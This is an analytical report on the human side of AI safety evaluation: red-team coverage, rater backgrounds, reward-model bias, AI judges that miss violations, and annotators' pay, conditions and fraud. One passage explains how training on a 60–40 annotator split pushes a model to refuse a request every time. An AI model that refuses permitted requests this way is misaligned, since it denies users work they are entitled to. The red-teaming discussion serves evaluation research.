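A few skilled people may be the best choice when they know how to look for the fault. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. The campaign is therefore nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable model as against the unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts might instead draw a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries from the unsafe model and once in 2,000 from the acceptable one. It would then take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to give evidence as strong as one failed campaign.

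But Kaur warns against counting an expert's attempts separately. Someone who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. An independent repeat requires another person, or a fresh start with nothing carried over. By this standard, the busiest people in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, who each made thousands of attempts, ran far fewer independent trials.

Experts with similar backgrounds can also miss the same things. Suppose only people who know a particular language can see a fault, and 1% of the population knows that language. The probability that none of n testers knows it is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.61 for 50 testers and 0.01 for 460.

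This calculation assumes that the organiser draws every tester independently and at random from the whole population, which rarely happens in real recruitment. If all 460 testers came from a country where only one person in 1,000 knows the language, the probability that none of them knew it would be 0.63, slightly higher than with 50 testers drawn from the whole population. Testers who recruit their friends would also be more alike than the calculation assumes.

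Having a speaker on the team isn't enough either, since they also have to think of trying the language. If only one speaker in five did so, the chance that 460 randomly drawn testers would all miss the fault would rise from 0.01 to 0.40. A speaker who makes only a few attempts may miss it too. The number of testers can therefore be a misleadingly high measure of coverage when a few people do most of the work.

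An organiser who knows about a gap can recruit someone to fill it. If the team lacks Tagalog, for example, one Tagalog speaker is more useful than hundreds of randomly chosen testers. The number and variety of testers matter most for gaps that nobody on the team has noticed.

### Gaps in topics, languages and cultures

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of three red-teaming exercises with those of conversations that ordinary users had flagged as bad. A program sorted all the conversations into 20 groups by similarity. The group about advice and recommendations contained about 30% of the conversations users had flagged, but only 0.5% of the conversations from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, 0.4% from DEF CON's and 1.3% from the researchers' own.

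Part of this gap is reasonable. People often ask chatbots for advice, so they run into many poor answers, while red teams concentrate on rarer and more serious harms. But three separate groups of testers neglected the same everyday failures, and more testers with the same instructions would probably not have helped.

Outsiders can miss cultural faults even when the conversation is in English. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. Most Americans would see nothing wrong with a model that says yes, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Another prompt is about packing an e-cigarette, which is illegal to bring into Singapore.

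Some failures are obvious only to people who test in the right language. Parrish and colleagues had an AI model check the answers of three open-weight models. It found that at most 1.7% of the English answers for any country were seriously ungrammatical, compared with 29% for India's other languages (Hindi and Tamil), 29% for Urdu and 22% for Bengali. Someone testing the same models only in English would have seen almost none of these failures. The rates may not apply to the best commercial models.

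Benchmarks that cover more countries often depend on very few people in each:

- *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) had two native speakers for each of ten countries. Half of the 20 were co-authors of the paper and the rest were freelancers from Upwork. All had to have a university degree.
- *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, had three annotators each for India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers warn that such small panels can't link disagreement to particular demographic traits.
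- Pluralis had three people judge each response. All four of its Hindi-speaking raters were Hindu, and its raters in Singapore were in Malay and Tamil groups, which left out the country's Chinese majority.

Two or three people can recognise a well-known taboo, so panels like these are useful for finding faults. They are much too small to estimate how many Indians or Kenyans would object to an answer.

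### Does background change safety judgements?

Researchers needed large, varied groups of raters to find out when it matters who makes the judgements. *DICES Dataset* (2023) supplied more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) linked ratings of chatbot answers to profiles of the 1,500 people who gave them, including samples that matched the British and American populations. Its participants came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X*, a 2026 study that used the data to train personalised models.

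Weidinger and colleagues tested whether belonging to the group under attack affects a person's judgement. They had 225 people try to make a Google model break rules against hate speech, stereotypes and other harms. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the difference was only 44% to 41% and could have been due to chance. The two sets of annotators didn't always see the same conversations, which may account for some of the gap. Belonging to the targeted group made no significant difference to how often people's attacks succeeded.

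More recent studies mostly find real but modest differences between groups. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people from 30 equally represented combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three collections of ratings, including DICES and D3CODE, whose annotators live in countries such as Egypt and China.

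| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Probability that a woman rates an image as more harmful than a man does | 0.55 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Probability that a Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater | 0.57 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Probability that someone aged 18–27 gives a higher score than someone aged 44 or over | 0.503 |
| Wang and colleagues | Variation among ratings of the same item explained by any one trait, DICES | at most 1.7% |
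| Wang and colleagues | The same, D3CODE | at most 6.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Extra agreement between people who share a trait | at most 3.1 percentage points |

In the first three rows, 0.5 would mean no difference. These figures are for how harmful people found an image themselves. The differences between groups were smaller when people judged how harmful others would find it. Rastogi and colleagues also chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the differences on ordinary images may be smaller still.

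The low percentages in Wang and colleagues' results can be misleading. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size call a conversation unsafe. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variation, and two people from the same group agree only one percentage point more often than two people from different groups. But a developer that hired only from the first group would report that most people consider the conversation unsafe, and one that hired only from the second would report the opposite. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that averaging removes individual quirks but not differences between groups.

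Individuals still differ much more than groups do. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four collections of ratings of hateful or offensive text. In the two analysed in full, no trait such as age or gender had a clear effect by itself once the statistical model allowed for how strict or lenient each annotator generally was. An earlier study of one of these collections had found demographic effects without making that allowance. That collection has 13,036 ratings by 262 people, about 50 each, so a few strict people in a small group can make the whole group look strict.

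Annotators' backgrounds mattered more for particular texts. For example, older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to explicitly hateful words. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators into two similar sets, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Some differences between groups may therefore come from the people a study happened to recruit.

The choice of annotators matters most in borderline cases. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in whether people called tweets sexist to the tweets themselves. Even so, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. This raises the probability of a sexist label from 50% for a White annotator to 85% for a similar Black annotator, but barely changes it for a tweet that a White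 annotator would label sexist 99% of the time.

In the same study, annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. A developer therefore couldn't use ethnicity as a substitute for country when choosing annotators. Such an extreme figure may come from a small number of people, so the study needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### Mistakes, unclear instructions and different values

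Annotators can disagree because one of them has made a mistake. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of someone whose attention drifts. Haste and fraud also cause errors. Showing people the same item again some days later can reveal mistakes, because a careless annotator will often give a different answer. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since someone who misunderstands a chemical formula will probably give the same wrong answer both times.

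Unclear instructions cause another kind of disagreement. When Weidinger and colleagues asked their annotators for reasons, they found that some disagreed over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and others over whether to blame the model when the attacker had forced it into a harmful answer. Two people with the same values could easily read the rule differently. Clarifying the rule would help, but the developer would then be making the moral choice instead of the annotators.

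When people understand the instructions and the facts, each answer consistently and still disagree, it is more likely that their values differ. One annotator may think a joke about religion is harmless, while another considers it degrading. More training might make them give the same answer, but only by replacing one person's opinion with the developer's.

These causes can be hard to tell apart. Korean raters in Pluralis agreed closely about responses to English prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9) but much less about responses to Korean prompts (about 0.5). The Korean prompts may have raised subtler cultural questions, but the difference could also come from the raters, because a data vendor's annotators judged the responses to English prompts and a group of researchers judged the responses to Korean ones.

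The right way to combine answers depends on why raters disagree. A majority vote works well for independent mistakes, but it can hide a minority's knowledge or values. If one person in ten recognises an insult, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of five raters will have a majority who recognise it. Almost every group will therefore label the insult safe, however many groups the developer hires.

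When two annotators differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, Weidinger and colleagues had a third person read the annotators' reasons and give a separate judgement. This lets a well-informed minority persuade someone, but it also gives the third person a lot of influence.

### From labels to a reward model

Training a reward model on people's choices doesn't separate patterns that reflect quality from those that reflect a shared bias. In a small example of such a bias, one of Sadab and Sakhawat's three annotators gave clearly higher ratings to models that used more emojis, another did so slightly, and the third did not. The average number of emojis accounted for almost 79% of the differences between the models' average ratings. When the researchers compared only answers with equal numbers of emojis, the model in sixth place moved to first.

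The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a bias like this would affect training. If people choose answer A over answer B with probability p, the reward model learns a difference in scores of

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 50 of 324 annotators make 80% of the comparisons. When two answers are equally good, these 50 choose the longer one 65% of the time, and the others have no preference. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% = 62% of such comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.49 points higher. Training on these scores pushes the main model towards longer answers. If all 324 annotators had contributed equally, the longer answer would have won about 52% of such comparisons and scored only 0.09 points higher.

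Training can also exaggerate a real difference in values. If 60% of annotators prefer a chatbot to refuse a certain request and 40% prefer it to answer, refusing gets the higher score. A model that only maximises its score will refuse every time, rather than 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which softens this effect. But if annotators are almost evenly split, replacing a few who do much of the labelling could reverse what the model does.

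A single person can have even more influence over a specialised dataset. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes training data for a system that detects harmful prompts. Six university students labelled the ambiguous cases, about 320 each. The researchers sorted these prompts by other models' estimates of how likely they were to be harmful, and gave each student a different range. The students first practised on 30 shared prompts, which should have reduced their differences, but one student's strictness could still determine the labels for a whole range. If ρ were 0.05, that student's 320 labels would be only as informative as about 19 independent ones.

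### From graders to a reported safety score

The same model can get a different safety score depending on who grades it. If Weidinger and colleagues had used only annotators from outside the targeted groups, they would have reported a failure rate of about 41% for hate speech instead of 50%.

Specialist graders can miss problems too. Rastogi and colleagues found that raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers all missed many images that their larger group of 637 raters considered biased or stereotyped. Some of this difference may come from the written policy rather than from the policy raters' backgrounds, which the researchers didn't record. Feffer and colleagues describe a similar limit in automated red-teaming, where developers train classifiers on existing collections of offensive text that cover only some kinds of offence.

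Developers often use an AI judge to grade more answers than people could. Parrish and colleagues adjusted their judge to match their human raters, so it could also learn the gaps in that group's views, including those left by the lack of Chinese Singaporeans. The grades also depended heavily on which model was the judge. One model received "Excellent" for safety in Hindi, but with a different judge its grade could have been as low as "Poor".

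The combined judge also missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had identified in the models with the fewest violations. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts and the judge misses 65% of those answers. Ignoring false alarms, the reported rate is 1.75%, so the model would pass a test with a limit of 2%. Testing it on ten times as many prompts would reduce random error but would not correct for the missed violations.

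Raters' mistakes are hardest to notice when the same people, or very similar ones, both provide the training feedback and grade the model. If they are wrong about which answers are safe, a model that has learned to give the answers they prefer will still score well when they test it.

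## How do pay and working conditions affect the quality of the work?

Annotators from different countries and with different opinions can still make the same mistakes if they work under the same conditions. If a vendor gives them all five minutes for a fact-check that needs twenty, they will all tend to miss the errors that take longest to find, and hiring more people on the same terms won't help.

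Much of the evidence about these conditions comes from organisations that campaign for workers. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. The union tested the questions on its own members, then advertised the survey on social media and through worker networks. The two groups told participants in the questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support worker organisations. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may overstate how common problems are across the workforce. But respondents named 28 vendors, so the complaints don't all come from one company.

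Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which had 1,100 members by June 2026, also campaigns for better conditions. WageIndicator, an organisation that collects data on pay, ran a survey with the association and reported the results in *Life After Meta* (2026). Only 57 people completed the survey, soon after Meta ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs. The respondents had earned an average of around $200 from their main platform or employer in the previous month.

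Neither survey measured accuracy. The answers show how people work and why they expect mistakes, but not how many mistakes they make.

### Time limits, training and unclear rules

In the US survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Telus paid for five minutes even if the check took ten, so the rater earned nothing for watching more of the video.

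In 2023 a worker who rated answers for Google's Bard chatbot said that an AI system flagged people who took too long. Google denied this and said that its contractor Appen was responsible for performance reviews, according to Fortune (2023).

Time limits can also distort red-teaming when workers are paid only if they succeed. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Two hours of skilled but unsuccessful attacks are useful evidence that a model is robust, but a worker who gets nothing for them has a good reason to repeat a known trick instead of trying something new.

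Andrew Lauzon, who rated answers for Google at the contractor GlobalLogic, said managers told raters to ask Gemini about anything they didn't know, because researching it themselves took too long. If Gemini gets a fact wrong, a rater who follows this advice will approve the same error in the answer, and training will reinforce it.

Training is often unpaid or missing. Of the respondents, 26% got no pay for training and 53% got none for qualification tests. A rater at WeLocalize said the company "suggests" training to avoid paying for it. At least once a month, 83% of respondents received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

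Google reportedly made this problem worse in late 2024. It had told raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical knowledge might therefore give a dangerous medical answer a good score because it is clearly written.

Workers often don't know how their employer scores them. Half of the respondents called the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% called them very unclear. Workers can't learn from a rejection that comes without a reason. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* reports that Kenyan moderators have testified that they could lose pay for missing targets even when the material was hard to interpret.

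There is experimental evidence that unclear instructions reduce accuracy. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly assigned 307 people to label images using precise rules, incomplete rules or a general standard that they had to interpret. (A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard.) People with precise rules were 14% more accurate than those with a standard, and reported 22% fewer images that they found hard to label.

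Clear rules help most when the client knows what the right answer is. A precise but mistaken rule would make everyone consistently wrong.

### Suspensions, distressing material and subcontractors

Almost a third of US respondents (31%) had been suspended, usually without pay. One Outlier worker emailed support and got what looked like an automated reply, then waited three months until a manager restored the account. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises a Business Insider investigation of documents that Outlier's owner, Scale AI, had left open to anyone with the link. The documents included lists that labelled some workers as cheating and others as "mistakenly banned".

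In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association has considered suing over the closure of Remotasks accounts in March 2024. Workers say they suddenly lost access and never received the pay they were due. Scale AI told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks (Rojas, 2025, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*).

Suspensions could harm quality by removing experienced workers and by making others avoid answers that an automated system might flag. A correct but unusual answer is riskier for them than a conventional one. This is plausible, but the testimony doesn't measure how often workers change an answer out of fear.

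Distressing material clearly harms some workers. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job writing sexual messages while posing as a chatbot. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), he describes the insomnia and post-traumatic stress that followed. In the Kenyan survey, six in ten people found their work mentally exhausting, though long hours and the fear of losing their jobs probably contributed. Of the US respondents, 62% said their employer offered no mental-health support.

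Scale AI says it warns people about sensitive content, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. But a Telus worker in the US survey feared that opting out would leave them with no work.

Exhausted workers probably miss more, though none of this testimony compares their accuracy with that of rested colleagues. Distress may also change who does the labelling. If the annotators most upset by violent images quit, those who remain may rate such images as less harmful than the original group would have.

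Subcontracting makes errors harder to correct. GlobalLogic hired some of its raters for Google through at least seven staffing firms, so a question about an ambiguous instruction might have to pass through three companies. The Bard raters could contact Google only through a comment box on each task. The president of the Kenyan workers' association told the AI Now Institute (2026) that workers had nobody to report problems to before they formed it.

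Workers may also fear the consequences of complaining. In September 2025, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after several complained about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to AFP. Google said GlobalLogic was responsible for working conditions as the employer, but that Google audits its suppliers and has a code of conduct for them. OpenAI said it has strict rules on safety and fair pay for its subcontractors, and Anthropic said it requires pay of at least $16 an hour.

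Outside assessments can test such promises. Sama invited Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that scores companies on working conditions, to assess its East African operations (Fairwork, 2025). Sama received no points in the first evaluation, then supplied more evidence. A Fairwork score measures how a company treats its workers, not how accurate their labels are.

### Does higher pay improve accuracy?

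In two early experiments on Mechanical Turk, higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, in which people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. The method of payment mattered more than the amount. Paying for a completed quota produced better work at lower cost than paying an equivalent rate for each piece.

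Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result when they asked 1,000 people to find 20 spelling mistakes in an article for 50 cents. They randomly offered some people an extra dollar for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and others an extra dollar however many they found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than people offered no bonus.

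The researchers also told some workers that a single correct answer would guarantee their basic pay. Among workers who weren't offered a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Fear of rejection had apparently made people more careful, which partly supports vendors' practice of rejecting poor work. But the task had right answers, and careful workers could expect to do well on it.

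Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks and found that bonuses improved quality only where spending longer did. A bonus can persuade someone to read an article twice, but it can't give them knowledge they lack, such as cardiology. They think earlier studies found no benefit because the tasks were easy or the instructions already made the required standard clear.

Laux and colleagues also tested a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of £4.50. It raised accuracy by about 3%, much less than clear rules did. People given both clear rules and the bonus were right about 87% of the time, but took 32% longer than those given neither. Workers would be paid for that extra time if the client paid by the hour, but not if the client paid by the task.

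Hourly pay reduces the incentive to rush, but vendors can restore that incentive by setting productivity quotas, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out. Mercor's retail expert was well paid but faced similar pressure to rush as the company shortened its time targets.

These experiments mostly tested whether the same kind of people work better for more money. They provide little evidence about using higher pay to attract specialists who wouldn't do the work for $15 an hour, which is the main reason to offer them $150.

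### Hidden chatbot use

An annotator can save effort by asking a chatbot for the answer. The client then pays for a person's judgement and gets a model's.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a chatbot to summarise a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the rate at about 30% on a similar task, and found that asking workers not to use chatbots and adding obstacles such as blocking copy and paste cut the rate by about half.

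More recent rates of AI use vary greatly by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed people in the United States about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They recorded keystrokes, looked for people who copied the questions and pasted in answers from elsewhere, and asked everyone whether they had used AI.

| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected chatbot use |
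|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, copy and paste blocked | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The groups are small. The 8% is four people, so the true rate for similar Prolific users could be from about 2% to 19%. But the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

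Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced chatbot use without producing good data. Among workers who couldn't copy and paste, 29.4% gave irrelevant or one-word answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. A client who counted only chatbot answers would have thought the data had improved.

A 2026 study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Both studies can be right, because the Prolific study looked for programs that fill in surveys by themselves, while Xu and Malkin found no AI agents and mainly caught people who pasted in text. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* that even the responses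 the Prolific study flagged looked more like traditional scripted bots than AI agents. Prolific has a commercial interest in a low figure, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check its detection tool.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed chatbot text in their data, and 28 of the 44 cited suspiciously fast completion as a sign. But the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the others. Their median time was about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference could be due to chance. A filter for fast answers may therefore remove careless people and leave chatbot users in the data.

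These rates come from surveys and short writing tasks, so they can't be applied directly to data vendors. But vendors have the same problem. Some people who used AI while training OpenAI's models were dismissed.

### Rented accounts and failures at vendors

Some people work through someone else's account, usually giving the owner a share of the pay. This lets them take work that a vendor offers only in certain countries or only to people who have passed a test. The vendor then records their judgements under the account holder's qualifications. One person could also rent several accounts and judge the same item more than once.

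Evidence of how often people rent accounts is indirect. In Xu and Malkin's study, 40.8% of the people in the five-minute Mechanical Turk group had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while nobody on Prolific did. The related addresses could mean that one person was using several accounts or that several people were working together, but they don't prove that anyone rented an account. They also can't confirm that the participants lived in the United States, as they were supposed to, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer appear to be in another country.

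Inc. magazine obtained internal Scale AI documents about fraud in Bulba Experts, a programme that supplied training data for Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the documents, which describe contributors submitting gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that nobody checked whether people had the required degrees, and that some people banned by Scale AI returned through a VPN. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said that it had removed spam before delivering data to customers. The documents are good evidence that contributors submitted bad work, but they don't show how much of it reached Google.

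Security failures can occur even when the annotators are good. Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents, totalling thousands of pages, in publicly accessible files. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects, and outsiders could edit some of the files. Someone who changed an instruction could have caused errors in the work of every annotator who followed it.

The 2026 attack on Mercor, which led Meta to pause its projects, came through a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software library. It may have exposed AI companies' training methods as well as workers' personal data. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a class action covering more than 40,000 people. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven such lawsuits (Bindley, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting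 and exposing personal data*, 2026). Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

### Do the risks follow countries or contracts?

Scale AI's managers responded to spam partly by refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This punishes many honest people. If 10% of accounts in a country were fraudulent, twice the rate in another country, blocking it would still remove nine honest workers for every fraudster, and the fraudsters are the most likely to come back through a VPN or a rented account.

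Nationality is also a poor explanation for these failures. Xu and Malkin required every participant to live in the United States and have an approval rating above 98%, yet suspected chatbot use was ten times as high on one platform as on the other. Some Mechanical Turk participants may have lied about their location, but that would show weak checks by the platform, not that people from a particular country do worse work. Time limits, unpaid training and unexplained suspensions also affected workers in the United States.

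How a platform recruits and manages people seems to matter more. Bradley reports that each respondent who met a strict quality threshold cost $8.26 on survey platforms with their own participant panels and $74.43 on open marketplaces, even though open marketplaces were the cheapest per response. Prolific sells access to its own panel, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

High pay changes the risks but doesn't remove them. Well-paid experts have less need to work several jobs at once, but expert rates give unqualified people more reason to lie about their degrees. Vendors can also waste the expertise they pay for. A biologist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people without doctorates were doing almost the same work. Mercor, whose contractors are highly paid, and Scale AI, whose workers are paid much less, both had serious security failures.

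To compare the tiers fairly, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people on different contracts and check their answers against a trusted standard. They would also have to separate the effect of pay from that of skill, because highly paid annotators usually differ from others in skill too.

### What quality checks catch

Many vendors and researchers mix hidden test questions with known answers into the work. This is a good way to find careless annotators if there are enough test questions. An annotator who gets 10% of items wrong has a 35% chance of answering all of ten test questions correctly, but only a 0.5% chance with 50.

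The leading chatbots all answered Xu and Malkin's reading-comprehension question correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think the first group probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without much thought. The question could therefore help identify careless respondents, but not those who pasted it into the chatbot too.

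Test questions cause a different problem when reasonable people disagree about the answer. Suppose a vendor requires 18 correct answers out of 20, and three of the questions are about whether jokes are offensive. An annotator who disagrees with the vendor about all three can score at most 17 and loses the job. If two of ten annotators disagree in this way and the other eight share the vendor's view, 64% of pairs agree about the jokes before the test and 100% agree afterwards. The data looks more reliable only because the vendor has removed the two who disagreed.

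Duplicate judgements catch mistakes that people make independently. If two annotators each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, they disagree on 18% of items, which someone can then review, and both give the same wrong answer on 1%. If one person uses both annotators' accounts, the answers are likely to match every time, and all the errors go unnoticed. The same happens to a lesser extent when two people ask the same chatbot or share a bias.

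Vendors can also pay people to agree with each other. In an experiment by Horton, Chen and Shaw, summarised in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), a penalty for disagreeing with other workers raised the average number of correct answers by almost half an answer, from 2.08. Paying for agreement makes sense for factual questions, where careful people tend to reach the same answer, but on questions of values it rewards people for guessing what others think. An annotator who finds an image harmful but expects 70% of colleagues to call it safe will earn more on average by calling it safe.

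Audits, in which a reviewer checks some of the finished work, can catch errors that two annotators share, but only if the reviewer knows more than they do. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer who lacked it had marked down a correct response. Managers discouraged appeals and advised producing more good work to raise the average score. A health evaluator in the US survey was sure that a model was wrong to suggest ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, although some clinical trials have found that it helps. An auditor with the same belief would have confirmed the mistake.

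## What would spread the work more widely, and at what cost?

Newcomers to freelance marketplaces need a record that clients trust. Pallais's experiment showed that a first job with a public rating can supply one, but someone has to pay for that job, and a skills test costs much less.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2019), in *Do Digital Skill Certificates Help New Workers Enter the Market?*, studied one of the largest marketplaces, which offered more than 300 multiple-choice tests on subjects such as English and programming languages. Freelancers who passed a test got a badge showing their score and its rank. The researchers sampled 46,791 freelancers and compared their work in the 14 days before and after they earned a new certificate, too short a time for them to learn much.

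An extra certificate raised the value of the projects freelancers won by 9.7%, or about $30 per project. But freelancers won only one extra project for every 63 certificates, and their chance of winning any project in a fortnight rose from 18% to about 18.2%. Certificates therefore did little to help people who hadn't yet won a first job. Freelancers with a few completed projects gained the most, almost 15% per project, while those with long records gained nothing. Clients' ratings didn't improve, which suggests that clients learned more about freelancers' skills from the certificates, but freelancers didn't become more skilled by earning them.

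A test can show that someone knows Java, but not that they meet deadlines. Freelancers can also hide poor results or have someone else take the test. Kässi and Lehdonvirta recommend tests that are cheap to take but hard to do well in.

The researchers couldn't rule out that certified freelancers took work from others, but thought it unlikely because certificates affected pay much more than they affected the number of projects freelancers won. They also saw only the projects freelancers won, not the ones they applied for. If freelancers applied for more work after a test, the true benefit is smaller than estimated.

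### Verified records and agencies

*Does Information Help or Hinder Job Applicants from Less Developed Countries* (Agrawal, Lacetera and Lyons, 2013) examined about 420,000 applications made on oDesk in January 2012 to clients in rich countries. The table shows the share of applications that led to a job.

| Applicant's country | Four or fewer earlier jobs on oDesk | More than four |
|---|---|---|
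| Rich | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Poorer | 1.7% | 3.7% |

Among applicants from poorer countries, the success rate was more than twice as high for experienced applicants as for beginners, while among those from rich countries it was about 70% higher. But the gap between the two groups of countries was wider among experienced applicants, at 7.7 percentage points, than among beginners, at 5.0. Experienced applicants from poorer countries also had a lower success rate than beginners from rich ones.

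After allowing for education, test scores and other visible traits, Agrawal and colleagues found that a longer work record multiplied the odds of being hired by 1.23 for applicants from rich countries and by 1.74 for applicants from other countries. The difference between the two groups was larger on fixed-price jobs, where clients couldn't monitor the work. This suggests that clients used the record to judge risk, though experience wasn't randomly assigned. The sample included only jobs with exactly one hire, so one applicant's gain was always another's loss, and the study can't show whether better information leads clients to hire more people.

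Agencies, small groups of freelancers who share a public rating, helped newcomers get their first job. *Landing The First Job* (Stanton and Thomas, 2014) found that newcomers in agencies on oDesk were at least 75% more likely to find work than similar newcomers on their own, and started on wages 20% higher. Freelancers who started on their own and later joined an agency raised their bids as soon as its name appeared on their profiles, and still found more work. The agency itself therefore probably caused much of the benefit.

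The head of the agency takes a share of members' earnings and can erase the feedback they received as members, so someone who leaves may have to start again. Agencies also recruit through existing friendships. Almost all of the 17 members of one agency lived in the same city and had attended the same university in Siberia. An agency can therefore spread work among more people while keeping it in the same places. Unaffiliated newcomers may have lost jobs to members, in which case the 75% advantage overstates the benefit to newcomers as a whole.

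### Limits on each person's share

A developer or data vendor decides who gets each task, so it can spread the work directly by capping the number of judgements per person, as NVIDIA did for ProfBench. The cost depends mainly on how expensive it is to add another annotator.

Suppose it costs F to recruit and train each person and c to buy each judgement. If everyone makes m judgements and the correlation within a person is ρ, the cost per effective judgement is

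(F/m + c) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is lowest when m = √(F(1 − ρ) / (cρ)), which is about 34 when F = $60, c = $1 and ρ = 0.05. The table shows the cost of 40,000 judgements under different caps.

| Judgements per person | People | Total cost | Effective sample size | Cost per effective judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 50 | $43,000 | 977 | $44.00 |
| 100 | 400 | $64,000 | 6,723 | $9.50 |
| 34 | 1,176 | $111,000 | 15,100 | $7.30 |
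| 20 | 2,000 | $160,000 | 20,513 | $7.80 |

A developer can also save money by buying fewer judgements from more people. Ten judgements from each of 400 people would cost $28,000 and have an effective sample size of about 2,760. That is nearly three times the effective sample size of 800 judgements from each of 50 people, for about two-thirds of the price.

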